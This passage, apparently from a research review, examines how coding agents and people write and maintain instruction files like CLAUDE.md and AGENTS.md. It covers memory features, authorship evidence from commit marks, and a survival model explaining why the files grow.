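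- **Project** notes cover current work, deadlines and decisions that Claude cannot work out from the code or its history.
- **Reference** notes give the location of information outside the project, such as an issue tracker.

Claude does not write notes about things it can derive from the code or that CLAUDE.md already covers. When it saves a note, a message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears. The developer can open, edit or delete the notes with `/memory`.

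Each auto memory note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists them all. At the start of a conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. It does not load the notes themselves, which Claude opens when it thinks it needs them. A correction can therefore fail to reach the model if its entry lies beyond the limit, or if Claude sees the entry but doesn't open the note. CLAUDE.md has no such limit in practice, since Claude Code loads the whole file at launch, up to 4 MiB. When the index nears its limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten it by moving detail into the notes and merging or dropping stale entries. Claude may then discard an old lesson without anyone deciding that the project no longer needs it.

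All copies of a repository on one machine share the same notes, but other machines and cloud sessions do not receive them. By default, the notes are also stored outside the repository, so they do not appear in a commit or pull request where the team could review them. This suits personal preferences, such as the length of explanations, but not facts about the project. One of Anthropic's examples of something to remember is that the API tests require a local instance of Redis, a database. Everyone who runs those tests needs to know this, but the note helps only one developer, and a colleague's agent may have to fail the same tests to learn it.

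A wrong note is hard to trace for the same reason. Suppose Claude wrongly notes, after one conversation with a developer, that the team no longer wants tests for small changes. It then leaves them out for that developer but writes them for everyone else. Colleagues can see that the developer's pull requests lack tests, but not the note that caused it.

### How other products do it

In Cursor, a developer types `/create-rule` and describes what the rule should cover. The agent writes the rule file, including the fields that determine when it applies, and saves it in `.cursor/rules`. The forum thread *One-time guided setup during onboarding* mentions a separate `/rules` command for Cursor's command-line tool. Someone who finds a mistake on GitHub can also tag @cursor on the issue or pull request to have the agent update the rule. Each method stores the rule in a file that the team can keep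 in git, as Cursor recommends.

In September 2025, Cursor also told users that a feature called Memories would generate notes automatically if they enabled it. The feature does not appear on the August 2026 rules page, so Cursor may have withdrawn it or moved it elsewhere.

GitHub Copilot has gone further towards storing what agents learn outside the repository's files. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory holds preferences, which apply to one user, and repository-level facts, which are available to everyone who uses the feature in that repository. Copilot's cloud agent, code reviewer and command-line tool share the same store. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ plans in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). In companies, an administrator has to enable it. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*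 warns administrators that the policy for preview features in the editor does not control this cloud memory.

Since these facts reach colleagues without a commit, GitHub relies on an automatic check. Copilot stores each fact with citations to the code that supports it. Before using a fact, it compares the citations with the current branch to confirm that the fact still holds. It deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. Copilot creates facts only from the activity of users with write access, but that activity can include unmerged pull requests. When GitHub (2026) described the design in January, it named outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories as its biggest concern.

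The citation check is good at finding outdated facts, but it does not test whether the code that supports a fact is correct. Before the clock change, the code in the tide-table project stored local times, so a statement that the service stores local times would have passed the check. A colleague reading that statement in a pull request might have objected.

Copilot can also ask a person for permission before saving a memory. In May 2026, GitHub changed the permission prompt to show whether the memory will be private or visible to all contributors (GitHub, 2026). Repository owners can later review and delete memories, or turn the feature off for the repository.

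In OpenAI's Codex, the `/init` command drafts AGENTS.md, and a separate memory feature is off until the user turns it on. OpenAI's *Memories* calls the feature a "helpful local recall layer" and tells teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other documentation in the repository. Anthropic makes a similar division, but Claude Code's memory is on by default.

The table compares the four products, but the details may change quickly. The Codex page dates from May 2026, Copilot's main page from June and Cursor's from August.

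| Product | Ways to have the agent write a shared file | What it keeps outside the repository | Where a person can stop a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `/init`, or "add this to CLAUDE.md" | Auto memory on one machine, on by default in local sessions | Edit prompt, depending on settings, and code review; for memory, `/memory` afterwards |
| Cursor | `/create-rule`, or tagging @cursor on GitHub | Automatic memories in 2025; none on the current rules page | Code review |
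| GitHub Copilot | A request to edit `copilot-instructions.md` | Facts shared across the repository and private preferences | Code review; for memory, a permission prompt and later deletion |
| OpenAI Codex | `/init`, or a request to edit AGENTS.md | Local memories, off by default | Code review; for memory, the choice to switch it on |

A mistaken repository fact in Copilot can affect every contributor who uses the feature, while a mistaken entry in Claude's auto memory affects one person's sessions on one machine. Yet the Copilot fact doesn't go through the code review that a one-line change to AGENTS.md would normally get.

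### Rules about the instruction files

Projects can regulate these edits in the instruction file itself. In Zarzycki's census, 52.7% of repositories have at least one rule that governs the instruction files, such as one that limits a file's length, requires two files to match, or tells the agent to record what it learns. (The 44.3% given earlier comes from a different label, which records a rule's subject.) Zarzycki did not count these kinds of rules separately, so the share of projects that tell the agent to update the file is unknown, though it is at most 52.7% if the models' labels are right.

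In the tide-table example, the developer asked for the rule. With a standing instruction to record lessons, Claude might instead propose a rule after each correction, and the developer would have to judge many more drafts, including some about mistakes that will never happen again.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a private repository that holds its owner's job applications, language study and administrative deadlines in plain text files. Three agent tools edit it daily under one AGENTS.md. Under the owner's "promote the lesson" policy, any mistake that could plausibly happen again must lead to a written rule or an automatic check, and a log entry giving the reason. Under the owner's other policy, "Records are appended, rules are asked", agents may add log entries, vocabulary items and job leads on their own, but they need the owner's explicit approval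 in the conversation before they edit a rule file, a skill or a check.

Some of the repository's rules clearly began with a mistake. One agent quoted a decision from an old log entry that a newer entry had reversed, so the owner added a rule that agents must check the newest entry first. Agents also kept estimating several hours for quick mechanical tasks, so another rule sets the normal estimate at one to five minutes and requires agents to give the actual time whenever an estimate is off by a factor of two or more. Of the 118 failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded, only 23 led to a new or edited written rule. Another 38 led to a fix in code or configuration, and the remaining 57 needed only a correction to the document concerned.

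The policy uses the owner's attention where an error would spread furthest. A wrong rule in AGENTS.md loads in every later session of all three tools, whereas a wrong job lead is a single bad entry. But records influence agents too. In the mistake with the reversed decision, the agent had relied on a log entry, which agents may add without asking. A team that adopts this division would still need a way to mark old records as out of date.

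It would also have to decide how to enforce the policy, since a sentence in AGENTS.md telling agents to ask first is only guidance. In Claude Code, a permission setting or a hook could block edits to the rule files.

### What review catches and what it costs

When a proposed rule changes only one line, a person can quickly check it for several faults that an agent's draft is likely to have. The first draft of the UTC rule was too narrow, and the developer noticed because they knew that other code would handle times. A reviewer may also know that the file already has a similar rule, and the system in *TellOnce* made most of its errors in such cases. They may also see that the rule is in the wrong file, or that a linter could check it.

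Such changes don't come up very often in shared files either. Zarzycki counted 106,279 commits that touched agent files in the census, or roughly 13 per file so far. Some files will have had many more, and about a quarter of the commits are marked as involving an agent. Still, reading every change to an instruction file usually adds little work to a team's ordinary code review.

A permission prompt is probably a weak safeguard when it looks like dozens of others that the developer has already accepted that day. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure covers prompts in general, most of which may be harmless, so it does not show that people approve bad rules at the same rate. A request in the conversation, as in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, at least separates a new rule from routine file edits. A pull request gives the reviewer more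 context, but reviewers may still overlook the instruction file. The study of configuration smells found that pull requests rarely included discussion of these files.

Developers can also save attention by reviewing many rules in one sitting. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command searches the instruction files for outdated or contradictory text, reports what it finds and proposes edits. Claude applies the edits only if the user asks. A developer could also go through auto memory at the same time and move notes that colleagues need into CLAUDE.md, where the team would see them for the first time.

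A reviewer can't tell by reading the rule "Store all times in UTC" whether Claude will follow it, or whether Claude would have used UTC without it.

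## Who writes the files in public repositories?

People and agents both write instruction files, often working on the same file, and nobody has measured how much of the text comes from each. The best evidence for popular projects comes from Zarzycki's census, in which 41.7% of instruction sets have at least one commit with a coding agent's mark, and 17.7% have a mark on the commit that created the file. A mark shows that an agent took part in a commit but not which sentences it wrote, and many agents leave no mark.

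Two people, or a person and an agent, can also write a rule together. In the tide-table example, the commit names both the developer and Claude, but it does not show that the developer supplied the idea and Claude the wording.

### The traces that agents, tools and people leave

Git stores an author name and e-mail address with every commit. These identify the account that made the commit, but the text may have come from elsewhere. If a developer pastes a paragraph from Claude into AGENTS.md and commits it, git records only the developer.

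Some agents, such as Cursor's, commit under their own names. *AgentPack* (2025), a dataset of code changes made with agents' help, reports that the author of these Cursor commits is "Cursor Agent". Claude Code usually leaves the developer as the author and adds a co-author line, typically `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`. Either trace is good evidence that an agent took part, but a co-author line applies to the whole commit. If a commit changes forty source files and one sentence of CLAUDE.md, the line doesn't show whether Claude wrote that sentence. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) notes a similar problem: when a commit lists several co-authors, the record doesn't show how they divided the work.

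Some instruction files contain signs of the tool that drafted them. Claude Code's `/init` command begins its drafts with a standard line, and Codex's `/init` command uses a recognisable set of headings. A file with Claude's opening line probably started as Claude's draft or as a copy of someone else's file, though the project may since have replaced everything below that line. A tool may also have drafted a file that has no such signs, because anyone can delete the line and other tools don't leave any.

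Two other signs suggest that text came from outside the project. Some development tools insert their own text between fixed delimiters, so a reader can be fairly sure that a program put it there. When the same paragraph appears in files from repositories with different owners, the text has a common source, but the match doesn't show who wrote it first or whether a person or an agent copied it.

### What the census found

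Zarzycki counted a commit as AI-marked if its message or author address contained a signature or co-author line from Claude, Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Aider or Gemini. The denominators in the table differ because 56 of the 5,998 instruction sets have no file history of their own.

| Trace | Counted among | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The creating commit is AI-marked | 5,942 instruction sets | 17.7% |
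| A later commit is AI-marked | 5,942 instruction sets | 36.4% |
| Any commit is AI-marked | 5,942 instruction sets | 41.7% |
| AI-marked commits | 106,279 commits to agent files | 24.5% |
| Generator signature | 5,998 instruction sets | 15.8% |
| Any trace in the text (signature, tool block or shared text) | 5,998 instruction sets | 19.4% |
| Trace in the text, or AI-marked creating commit | 5,942 instruction sets | 33.1% |
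| Changed after creation | 5,942 instruction sets | 81.8% |

The 33.1% includes files with a paragraph from another project, which a person may have written, and files with a few lines from a development tool. It leaves out files that a person created and an agent later edited. For these reasons, it doesn't measure the share of files that AI wrote.

The counts behind the table also give a rough check on how complete the commit marks are. In 913 instruction sets, the text carries a trace but the creating commit has no agent's mark. Of all the sets with a text trace, only 218 lack a generator signature, so at least 695 of the 948 sets with a signature (73%) began in an unmarked commit. Most likely, a developer ran `/init`, read the draft and committed it by hand, though some may have copied a file that already had the signature or added the draft to an existing file. Even so, commit marks probably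 miss most of the files that Claude's generator started.

Adding those 695 sets to the 1,054 whose creating commit has an AI marker gives 1,749, or 29.4%. An agent therefore probably helped write the first version of at least 29% of instruction sets, well above the 17.7% found from commit markers alone.

AI marks also cluster by project. Of the sets that began in an AI-marked commit, 70% have a later one, compared with 29% of the rest. Developers who had an agent draft the file may be more likely to let agents maintain it, or they may simply be the ones who leave the co-author line switched on.

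Generator signatures become less common as projects become more popular. They appear in 17.1% of instruction sets in the lowest tier of stars and 9.4% in the highest, although the latter is only about five sets. These figures mostly measure the use of Claude's generator, because it leaves an exact sentence while Codex's leaves only headings. Of the 948 sets with a signature, 692 have Claude's opening line word for word.

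Of the file sets with a generator signature, 82.4% changed after creation, almost the same as the 81.7% among the others, though Zarzycki did not adjust for the age of the files. A single later commit counts as a change, whether it rewrites the file, corrects a typo or adds more text from an agent, so the figure doesn't show that people have reworked the generated drafts.

In smaller projects, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that 95.8% of `.cursorrules` files had a single contributor and 67.3% never changed after their creation. It is usually unclear whether the contributor wrote the text or asked Cursor for it.

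*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found a visible agent trace in the first commit of about 25% of the files it studied. It used the dataset by Galster and colleagues, but excluded files under 20 lines and files that only point to another file. Counted by file, the census figures are 22.7% for CLAUDE.md and 13.5% for AGENTS.md. Excluding short files may explain some of the difference, since long files are more likely to be generated, but neither study tested this.

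### What the marks miss

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, show how much the number of agent commits found depends on which traces researchers look for. They searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, for four kinds of trace: an agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a suffix on the developer's name, and configuration files. Accounts and message signatures together identified 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025. The account alone identified 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

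Khosravani and Mockus also searched commit messages, so their census does not have that gap. But their total of 850,157 includes only commits that at least one method found. They cannot count commits that Claude helped to write but that carry neither trace, so they call the total a lower bound.

A researcher who looked only at commits could miss agent use in roughly four out of ten projects that show other signs of it. In the archive's April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a Claude configuration file, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of projects with any sign of agent use have none in their commits. Some of these projects may have added a file and never used the agent, so the true share of missed projects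 may be lower by an unknown amount.

How often commits reveal an agent's work depends heavily on the agent. Khosravani and Mockus compared the agent commits they found with AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 identifiable commits, whereas Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 identifiable commits. Codex often works in the cloud and proposes its changes as a pull request. Many projects then squash the request, merging all its commits into one, which can remove the agent's name from the commit record. The commit search found Codex in 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests.

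Uneven signing by AI tools probably distorts the census. Among adopters with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88.0% have a mark from Claude. Claude Code is widely used, but it also signs more consistently than its competitors. Uneven signing may also partly explain why a lower share of AGENTS.md files than CLAUDE.md files are AI-marked. Projects that use Codex have a reason to keep an AGENTS.md, and if Codex drafts the file in a squashed pull request, the creating commit may look like a person's work. The lower share therefore doesn't show that people write more of the AGENTS.md files.

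Developers can also turn the marks off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators disable its attribution line. Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. The number of marked commits could therefore rise or fall because of a software update, without any change in who writes the text.

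Some projects prohibit the marks in writing. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that ban agents from ever signing a commit. If a CLAUDE.md contains such a ban and Claude obeys it, Claude's later edits to that file will also look like a person's. But the census found bans in only 141 repositories, which is 7.5% of those with commit-message rules and a little over 2% of those with instruction files. Written bans can therefore account for only a small part of the missing marks, though they can hide nearly all agent activity in the projects that have them.

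A census of public repositories also cannot establish who writes the files that developers never commit. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files exclude all of them through `.gitignore`, the list of files that git should not track.

### Can a detector find the unsigned commits?

Researchers could try to recognise an agent's commits by their style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They labelled agents' commits by their signatures, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to tell these commits from people's. The best detector they ran on the full test set scored a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit 86% of the time.

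Only 5.9% of the commits in the test set were labeled as an agent's, or 59 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 commits, the detector flags about 88, of which 29 are labeled as an agent's and 59 as a human's. It misses the other 30 agent commits. Only a third of its flags match the labels, but some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because an unsigned commit by an agent would be labeled as a human's in this data.

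The detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. When the researchers compared Claude's commits with human commits of similar size, the detector's score for Claude fell from 86% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The study covered commits of all kinds, and the detector may be more or less accurate on changes to instruction files. Agents make a larger share of the commits to these files, so a flag would be correct more often if the detector's error rates stayed the same. But these changes are mostly prose, and a person who writes a careful rule may also write a long commit message. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors to choose commits for closer review and treating signature counts as a lower bound.

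Closer review does not always establish whether AI wrote a change either. The researchers describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the commits had no agent's signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the available evidence did not show who was right.

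### Marked text that a person wrote

Marks can also overstate an agent's share. If a developer writes ten rules by hand and asks Claude to commit them, Claude by default adds its co-author line to a commit that contains none of its own prose. Squashing a pull request can have the same effect if the co-author line is kept, because the line then applies to every change in the request, including those that people committed themselves.

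Khosravani and Mockus checked by hand whether the commits their searches found were made by agents. In both samples of 92 commits found by searching for agents' own accounts, all were. For commits found by signatures in their messages, they confirmed 75.0% of the sample from the October 2025 archive and 90.5% of the sample from April 2026. Searching for the author name "Claude" was unreliable because some developers have that name, and in one sample of eight commits, none was an agent's.

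The readers classified seven of the 146 confirmed message signatures (4.8%) as human work with an agent's co-author line. This suggests that cases like the ten handwritten rules are uncommon, but the readers relied mainly on commit messages, which don't show who typed each line. The sample also covered commits of all kinds, and developers may be more likely to dictate rules than code.

Files can also change names, which makes the commit that created a file a poor guide to who wrote it. In 396 census repositories that began with CLAUDE.md, that file later became a pointer to AGENTS.md. Two-thirds of these conversions happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md, so the new file probably contained text that was already months old. The new file appears to be written by whoever moved the text, even if Claude drafted it and a person moved it, or the reverse. Renaming a file has the same effect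 because the census tracks files by path, so the history starts again at the new name.

### Bounds for one file

An invented example shows how far these traces can narrow the answer. A project has a CLAUDE.md with 50 lines, and git can list the commit that last changed each one. All 50 come from three commits:

| Commit | Agent's mark | Lines in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the file, which opens with Claude's standard line | No | 30 |
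| Adds rules on testing | Yes | 12 |
| Adds rules on releases | No | 8 |

Counting only the marked commit gives an agent share of 12 lines in 50, or 24%. But that assumes Claude wrote all of the marked lines and none of the others. Without that assumption, the share must lie between two bounds:

```
known agent lines / all lines  ≤  agent share  ≤  1 − known human lines / all lines
```

Commit marks alone don't show for certain whether an agent or a person wrote any given line, so the agent-written share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The standard opening line almost certainly came from `/init`, which raises the lower bound to 1 line in 50, or 2%. Four of the testing rules match the project's 2019 contribution guide word for word, so people wrote them, and the upper bound falls to 92%. The public record can't narrow the range much further.

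Private records can narrow the range much further. Suppose the developer kept the original `/init` draft, which shows that 25 of the first 30 lines are unchanged and that the developer rewrote the other five. A log of the later session shows that Claude wrote the eight testing rules that did not come from the guide. Nobody remembers who wrote the eight lines on releases. That makes 33 known agent lines and nine known human lines, so the agent share is between 66% and 82%.

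In this file, attributing lines by the marked commit wrongly credits Claude with four lines and misses 25 that it wrote. Another project could have the opposite error. The census's commit figures combine thousands of such files, and no study measures either error for instruction files, so the census's figures cannot be converted into the share of text that agents wrote.

The 66% also measures only who worded the lines. The eight testing rules count as Claude's even if the developer told Claude which ones to write. The figure is therefore right for studying how agents phrase instructions, but poor for studying who decides what agents must do.

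### Text from tools and other projects

Development tools, rather than the project's developers or their agent, write some of the text. The census found blocks written by such tools in 93 instruction sets, or 1.6%. In 44 of them, the block came from the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites. This block is a warning that the framework's programming interface may differ from what the model learned in training. Turborepo and Nx, which manage builds in repositories with many packages, write similar blocks. The issue tracker beads and Laravel Boost, an add-on for a PHP framework, do too.

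So a developer who uses one of these tools may find new guidance in the instruction file without having asked an agent for it. The tool's makers presumably wrote it, or had an agent write it, but the commit carries the name of whoever committed the file. If that commit also has Claude's co-author line, the census counts it as AI-marked even though Claude may never have edited the block.

Zarzycki identified the blocks by their delimiters, so the count would miss a project that removed the delimiters but kept the text. The 1.6% also covers only the tools included in the search. The share is small, but the blocks let a framework's makers reach the agents in many projects at once.

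Copying between projects is also uncommon by the census's strict measure. In 3.4% of instruction sets, at least one paragraph of 80 characters or more appears word for word in the files of at least two other owners. About half of these sets also contain generator text or a tool's block, which may explain the match. The other 104, or 1.7% of all sets, have neither. The most notable shared text is general guidelines on how coding agents should behave, which appear in 32 instruction sets.

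Whole files are copied even less often. Zarzycki broke each file into short fragments and counted two files as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the distinct fragments across the pair appeared in both. Sixty instruction sets (1.0%) were near-duplicates of another owner's file.

These figures probably understate how much projects borrow. Changing one word in a paragraph breaks an exact match, and an agent that adapts another project's rules will usually change more than that. A paragraph copied from a blog post or a small repository also goes undetected unless two other owners in the census used it. But the low rate of exact copying shows that most of these files are not standard templates with a new project name at the top.

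Finding the same paragraph in several projects' files is weak evidence for or against AI authorship. A developer may have copied rules that another person wrote, or a model may have produced the same advice for several projects. Commit histories can show which project in the census published the text first, but all of them may have taken it from somewhere else.

### Counting line by line

Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. A researcher could run it on every instruction file and count the lines from AI-marked commits. Some lines would be misattributed, because an agent that reformats a file becomes the last author of lines whose wording it didn't choose. This would still be better than counting commits, which treats a one-word change the same as a 200-line addition.

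No published study appears to have separated agents' edits to instruction files from people's in this way. GHAgentFiles, the dataset by Cardoen, Mens and Decan, has the file histories needed to try this. *GHAgentCI* (2026), which links to that dataset, follows each revision of the workflow files that run agents automatically, but its evidence that a workflow uses an agent does not establish who wrote the workflow. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) is a plan for a study that will combine the histories of instruction files with agents' pull requests and commits, but it treats each commit as one change.

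Session logs would be better evidence than commits. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collects records of 635,886 sessions by GitHub's cloud agents in 40,565 popular public repositories, including each file edit the agents made. A researcher could compare the agents' edits to AGENTS.md with the merged lines to see which ones a person had changed. The logs also include the prompts, so they could show whether a person dictated a rule, asked for one in general terms or never mentioned the instruction file. They cover only agents on GitHub's platform, not the sessions that developers run in Claude Code on their own machines.

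## Why do the files keep growing?

Instruction files grow because people and agents add rules much more often than they delete them. When a file shrinks, it is usually because a single commit removed most of its contents. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that maintainers keep old rules because they no longer know why anyone added them. The evidence for growth is good, although the typical file grows far less than the average. The evidence for Chakrabarti's explanation is weaker, because it comes from the timing of deletions and nobody asked maintainers why they kept a rule.

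### How often the files change

Studies seem to disagree about how often these files are edited. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed after creation. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, report that 40.4% of the files in their maintenance analysis had only one recorded modification. In Zarzycki's census, however, 81.8% of instruction sets had changed since creation.

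| Study | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files, late 2025 | 50% never changed, 23% changed once |
| Sun and colleagues | `.cursorrules` files, mostly in small projects | 67.3% never changed |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 files in agent-using repositories, 2025 | More than one commit for 67.0% of CLAUDE.md, 59.8% of Copilot and 59.4% of AGENTS.md files |
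| Shanto and colleagues | 448 files with edits in agents' pull requests | 40.4% have one recorded modification |
| Cardoen and colleagues | 72,100 file histories up to July 2026 | 3.3 revisions per file on average, including its creation |
| Zarzycki | Popular, active repositories, October 2026 | More than one commit for 80.0% of AGENTS.md and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study could observe. When Mohsenimofidi and colleagues collected their files, the AGENTS.md format was only a few months old, so many of the files had had little time to change. Shanto and colleagues collected 3,387 files but took the edits from AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests, which recorded edits for only 448 files. AIDev doesn't include changes that developers commit directly, so a file with one recorded modification may have had many others.

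The census is biased in the other direction because it includes only files that still exist in popular, recently active repositories, so it misses files that projects deleted or abandoned. Its files are not especially old, since 42% of the projects with instruction files had adopted them since May 2026. Popular, active projects probably edit their files more than most. CLAUDE.md files changed less often than AGENTS.md files, most likely because so many of them only point to AGENTS.md.

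The studies agree more closely that edits tend to add more text than they remove. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' data, the median commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words in all three formats. Two people labelled 100 random commits by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 66 commits added instructions and 32 changed the wording or scope of existing ones. Some commits got more than one label, and only 19 of the 139 labels were for deletions.

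Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 169 commits to the ten files that had changed most. Of these commits, 78 added instructions to existing sections and 23 removed instructions from them. Whole sections were added in 26 commits and removed in two. Shanto and colleagues counted changes to headings, and 4,297 of the 5,396 they recorded (80%) were additions. That count may include headings in newly created files, which would exaggerate the imbalance. But additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 of their subject categories, and the typical update to an AGENTS.md file deleted no lines.

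### Following single instructions

A commit that adds ten lines and deletes eight makes the file two lines longer, but those counts don't show whether anyone dropped an old rule or just reworded it. Chakrabarti therefore tracked individual instructions from one version of a file to the next. The study starts from the repositories that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected, all with some contribution from coding agents. It covers 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 repositories.

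An instruction in this study is a single imperative clause. A program splits each file at its list items and other formatting, then into sentences, and leaves out headings, code, tables and very short fragments. It then compares each version with the next, first pairing instructions with identical text, then those that are identical after normalisation, and finally those with a similarity score above 70. Unpaired instructions count as removed if they are in the older version and as added if they are in the newer one.

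If a developer changes "Store all times in UTC" to "Always store all times in UTC", the two versions should match, so the instruction keeps its age. If the developer changes it to "Use timezone-aware datetimes", the program will probably record one removal and one addition, even though the developer may consider it the same rule. Chakrabarti checked the program against 50 version changes that people had matched by hand. Every match it made was correct, and it found 93.3% of the matches it should have.

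Files grew mainly by gaining instructions. On average, a file's instruction count more than tripled, peaking at 226% above the count in its first version (95% interval: about 181% to 272%). The average instruction became only 5% longer.

A minority of files with very large increases pulls this average up. In the median file with more than one version, the count rose by only about 19%. Among repositories with more than one version, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost them. The median file had 39 instructions in its last version, and one in ten had about 131 or more.

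Much of the growth comes early. The average instruction count was 103% above its starting level after a quarter of the file's recorded lifetime, 179% at the halfway point, 206% at three quarters and 222% at the end. Additions continued, with an average net gain of 4.7 instructions per commit across 19,267 commits that were not wholesale rewrites. Growth in the average count slows at least partly because that average includes the rewrites.

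### Growth, rewrite and regrowth

Chakrabarti defines a wholesale rewrite as a commit that removes at least 75% of a file's instructions at once, provided the file has at least five. There were 1,077 such commits, and they account for 67.2% of all removals. The totals show what became of every instruction in the study:

| Outcome by the last recorded version | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
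| Still in the file | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| Removed in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Deleted in another commit | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| Moved to another instruction file | 682 | 0.3% |

The boundary between a rewrite and ordinary deletion is somewhat arbitrary. A commit that removes half of a file's instructions falls in the third row, even though it may have been made without considering each instruction individually. Among files with at least three commits, lowering the threshold for a rewrite from 75% to 25% raises the share of removals that occur in rewrites from 66.1% to 85.5%.

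The median rewrite removes 52 instructions and adds 12. In 30.6% of rewrites, no instructions remain. Some maintainers may have moved the text instead of discarding it. Chakrabarti found text moving to another instruction file in only 3.3% of rewrites, but the study does not cover skills, and maintainers have moved guidance into skills in earlier examples such as Google's `adk-python`.

Chakrabarti examined the 52 files with ten commits on record both before and after their first rewrite. The median file grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, shrank by 73.1% in the rewrite, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. Ten commits later, it was still 60.7% smaller than before the rewrite.

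The regrowth looks faster partly because the same number of new rules is a larger share of a shorter file. As a share of their size just before the rewrite, these files gained about 2.1% per commit before it and about 1.2% after. But in a larger group of 111 files with five commits on each side of the rewrite, growth was faster afterwards even by this measure. Files clearly keep growing after a rewrite, but whether they grow faster than before depends on which files and how many commits are included.

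Maintainers rarely state why they rewrite a file. Chakrabarti examined the subject lines of 1,018 rewrite commits and found that 5.0% included a mention of the file being too long or needing trimming. None included a mention of the file having stopped working. Subject lines have little room for explanation, but these provide no evidence for Chakrabarti's claim that files grow "until agents become non-functional".

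Rewrites sometimes remove rules that a project still wants. Of the later instructions that restated a removed one, 60% brought back something deleted in a rewrite. Rewrites account for 67% of all removals, so 60% is roughly what one would expect if maintainers regretted those removals as often as any others.

### A model of growth

The deletion hazard is the chance that an instruction still in the file is individually deleted at the next commit, given its age. Age here is the number of commits to the file since the instruction appeared. Chakrabarti found that the hazard falls with age, and that this formula fitted best of the five tested:

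```
h(a) = s · exp(−b · a)
```

Here *a* is the age, *s* sets the overall level of the hazard and *b* sets how quickly it falls. The fitted values are *s* = 0.072 and *b* = 0.222, so the hazard halves about every 3.1 commits. It is 5.8% at age 1, 2.4% at age 5 and 0.8% at age 10.

An instruction stays in the file only if it survives every commit. Its chance of never being individually deleted is therefore the product of its chances of surviving each one:

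```
share never deleted = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …
```

An endless product of numbers below 1 can shrink to zero. It does so here if the hazard stays constant, because even a 3% risk eventually catches every instruction. But when the hazard falls by the same proportion at each commit, all the hazards together add up to a finite number:

```
h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … = s · exp(−b) / (1 − exp(−b)) ≈ 0.29
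```

With a finite sum, and each single hazard below 1, the product stops above zero. About 94.2% of instructions survive the first commit after their own, 82.0% survive five and 76.9% survive ten. The share then levels off at 74.5%. (This calculation starts at age 1, the first commit at which anyone could delete the instruction. Starting at age 0 would give about 69%.)

Suppose every commit adds six instructions, a number chosen to give growth close to the observed rate. In the long run about 74.5% of them remain, so the list grows by about 4.5 instructions per commit for as long as commits continue. The table compares this with a constant hazard of 3%, which is close to the best constant value in Chakrabarti's data.

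| Commits | Instructions added | Left if the hazard falls with age | Left if the hazard is always 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 51 | 53 |
| 20 | 120 | 96 | 91 |
| 50 | 300 | 231 | 156 |
| 100 | 600 | 454 | 190 |

With the constant hazard, the list levels off at 200 instructions, where a typical commit deletes as many as it adds, but with the falling hazard it keeps growing. The two columns hardly differ for the first 20 commits, and the files with more than one version in the study average only about 11 commits, not counting rewrites. The prediction of endless growth therefore depends on the minority of files with long histories.

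These figures exclude wholesale rewrites, which remove twice as many instructions as individual deletions do. The 74.5% is the share that would remain if nobody ever rewrote a file, so it does not predict how many rules a real CLAUDE.md will keep. The column that reaches 454 likewise assumes 100 commits without a rewrite. The model is more useful for explaining why a file grows between rewrites.

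Some evidence supports the assumption that additions continue at a steady rate. Chakrabarti found that commits to files twice as long added about 10% more instructions, so length alone doesn't seem to discourage people or agents from adding rules.

The values of *s* and *b* also hide large differences between projects. Chakrabarti estimated the hazard separately in 430 repositories with at least five deletions, then combined the results. Within one standard deviation of the combined estimate, *b* ranges from about 0.08 to 0.59. If *s* stays at 0.072, the share never deleted ranges from 43% to 91%.

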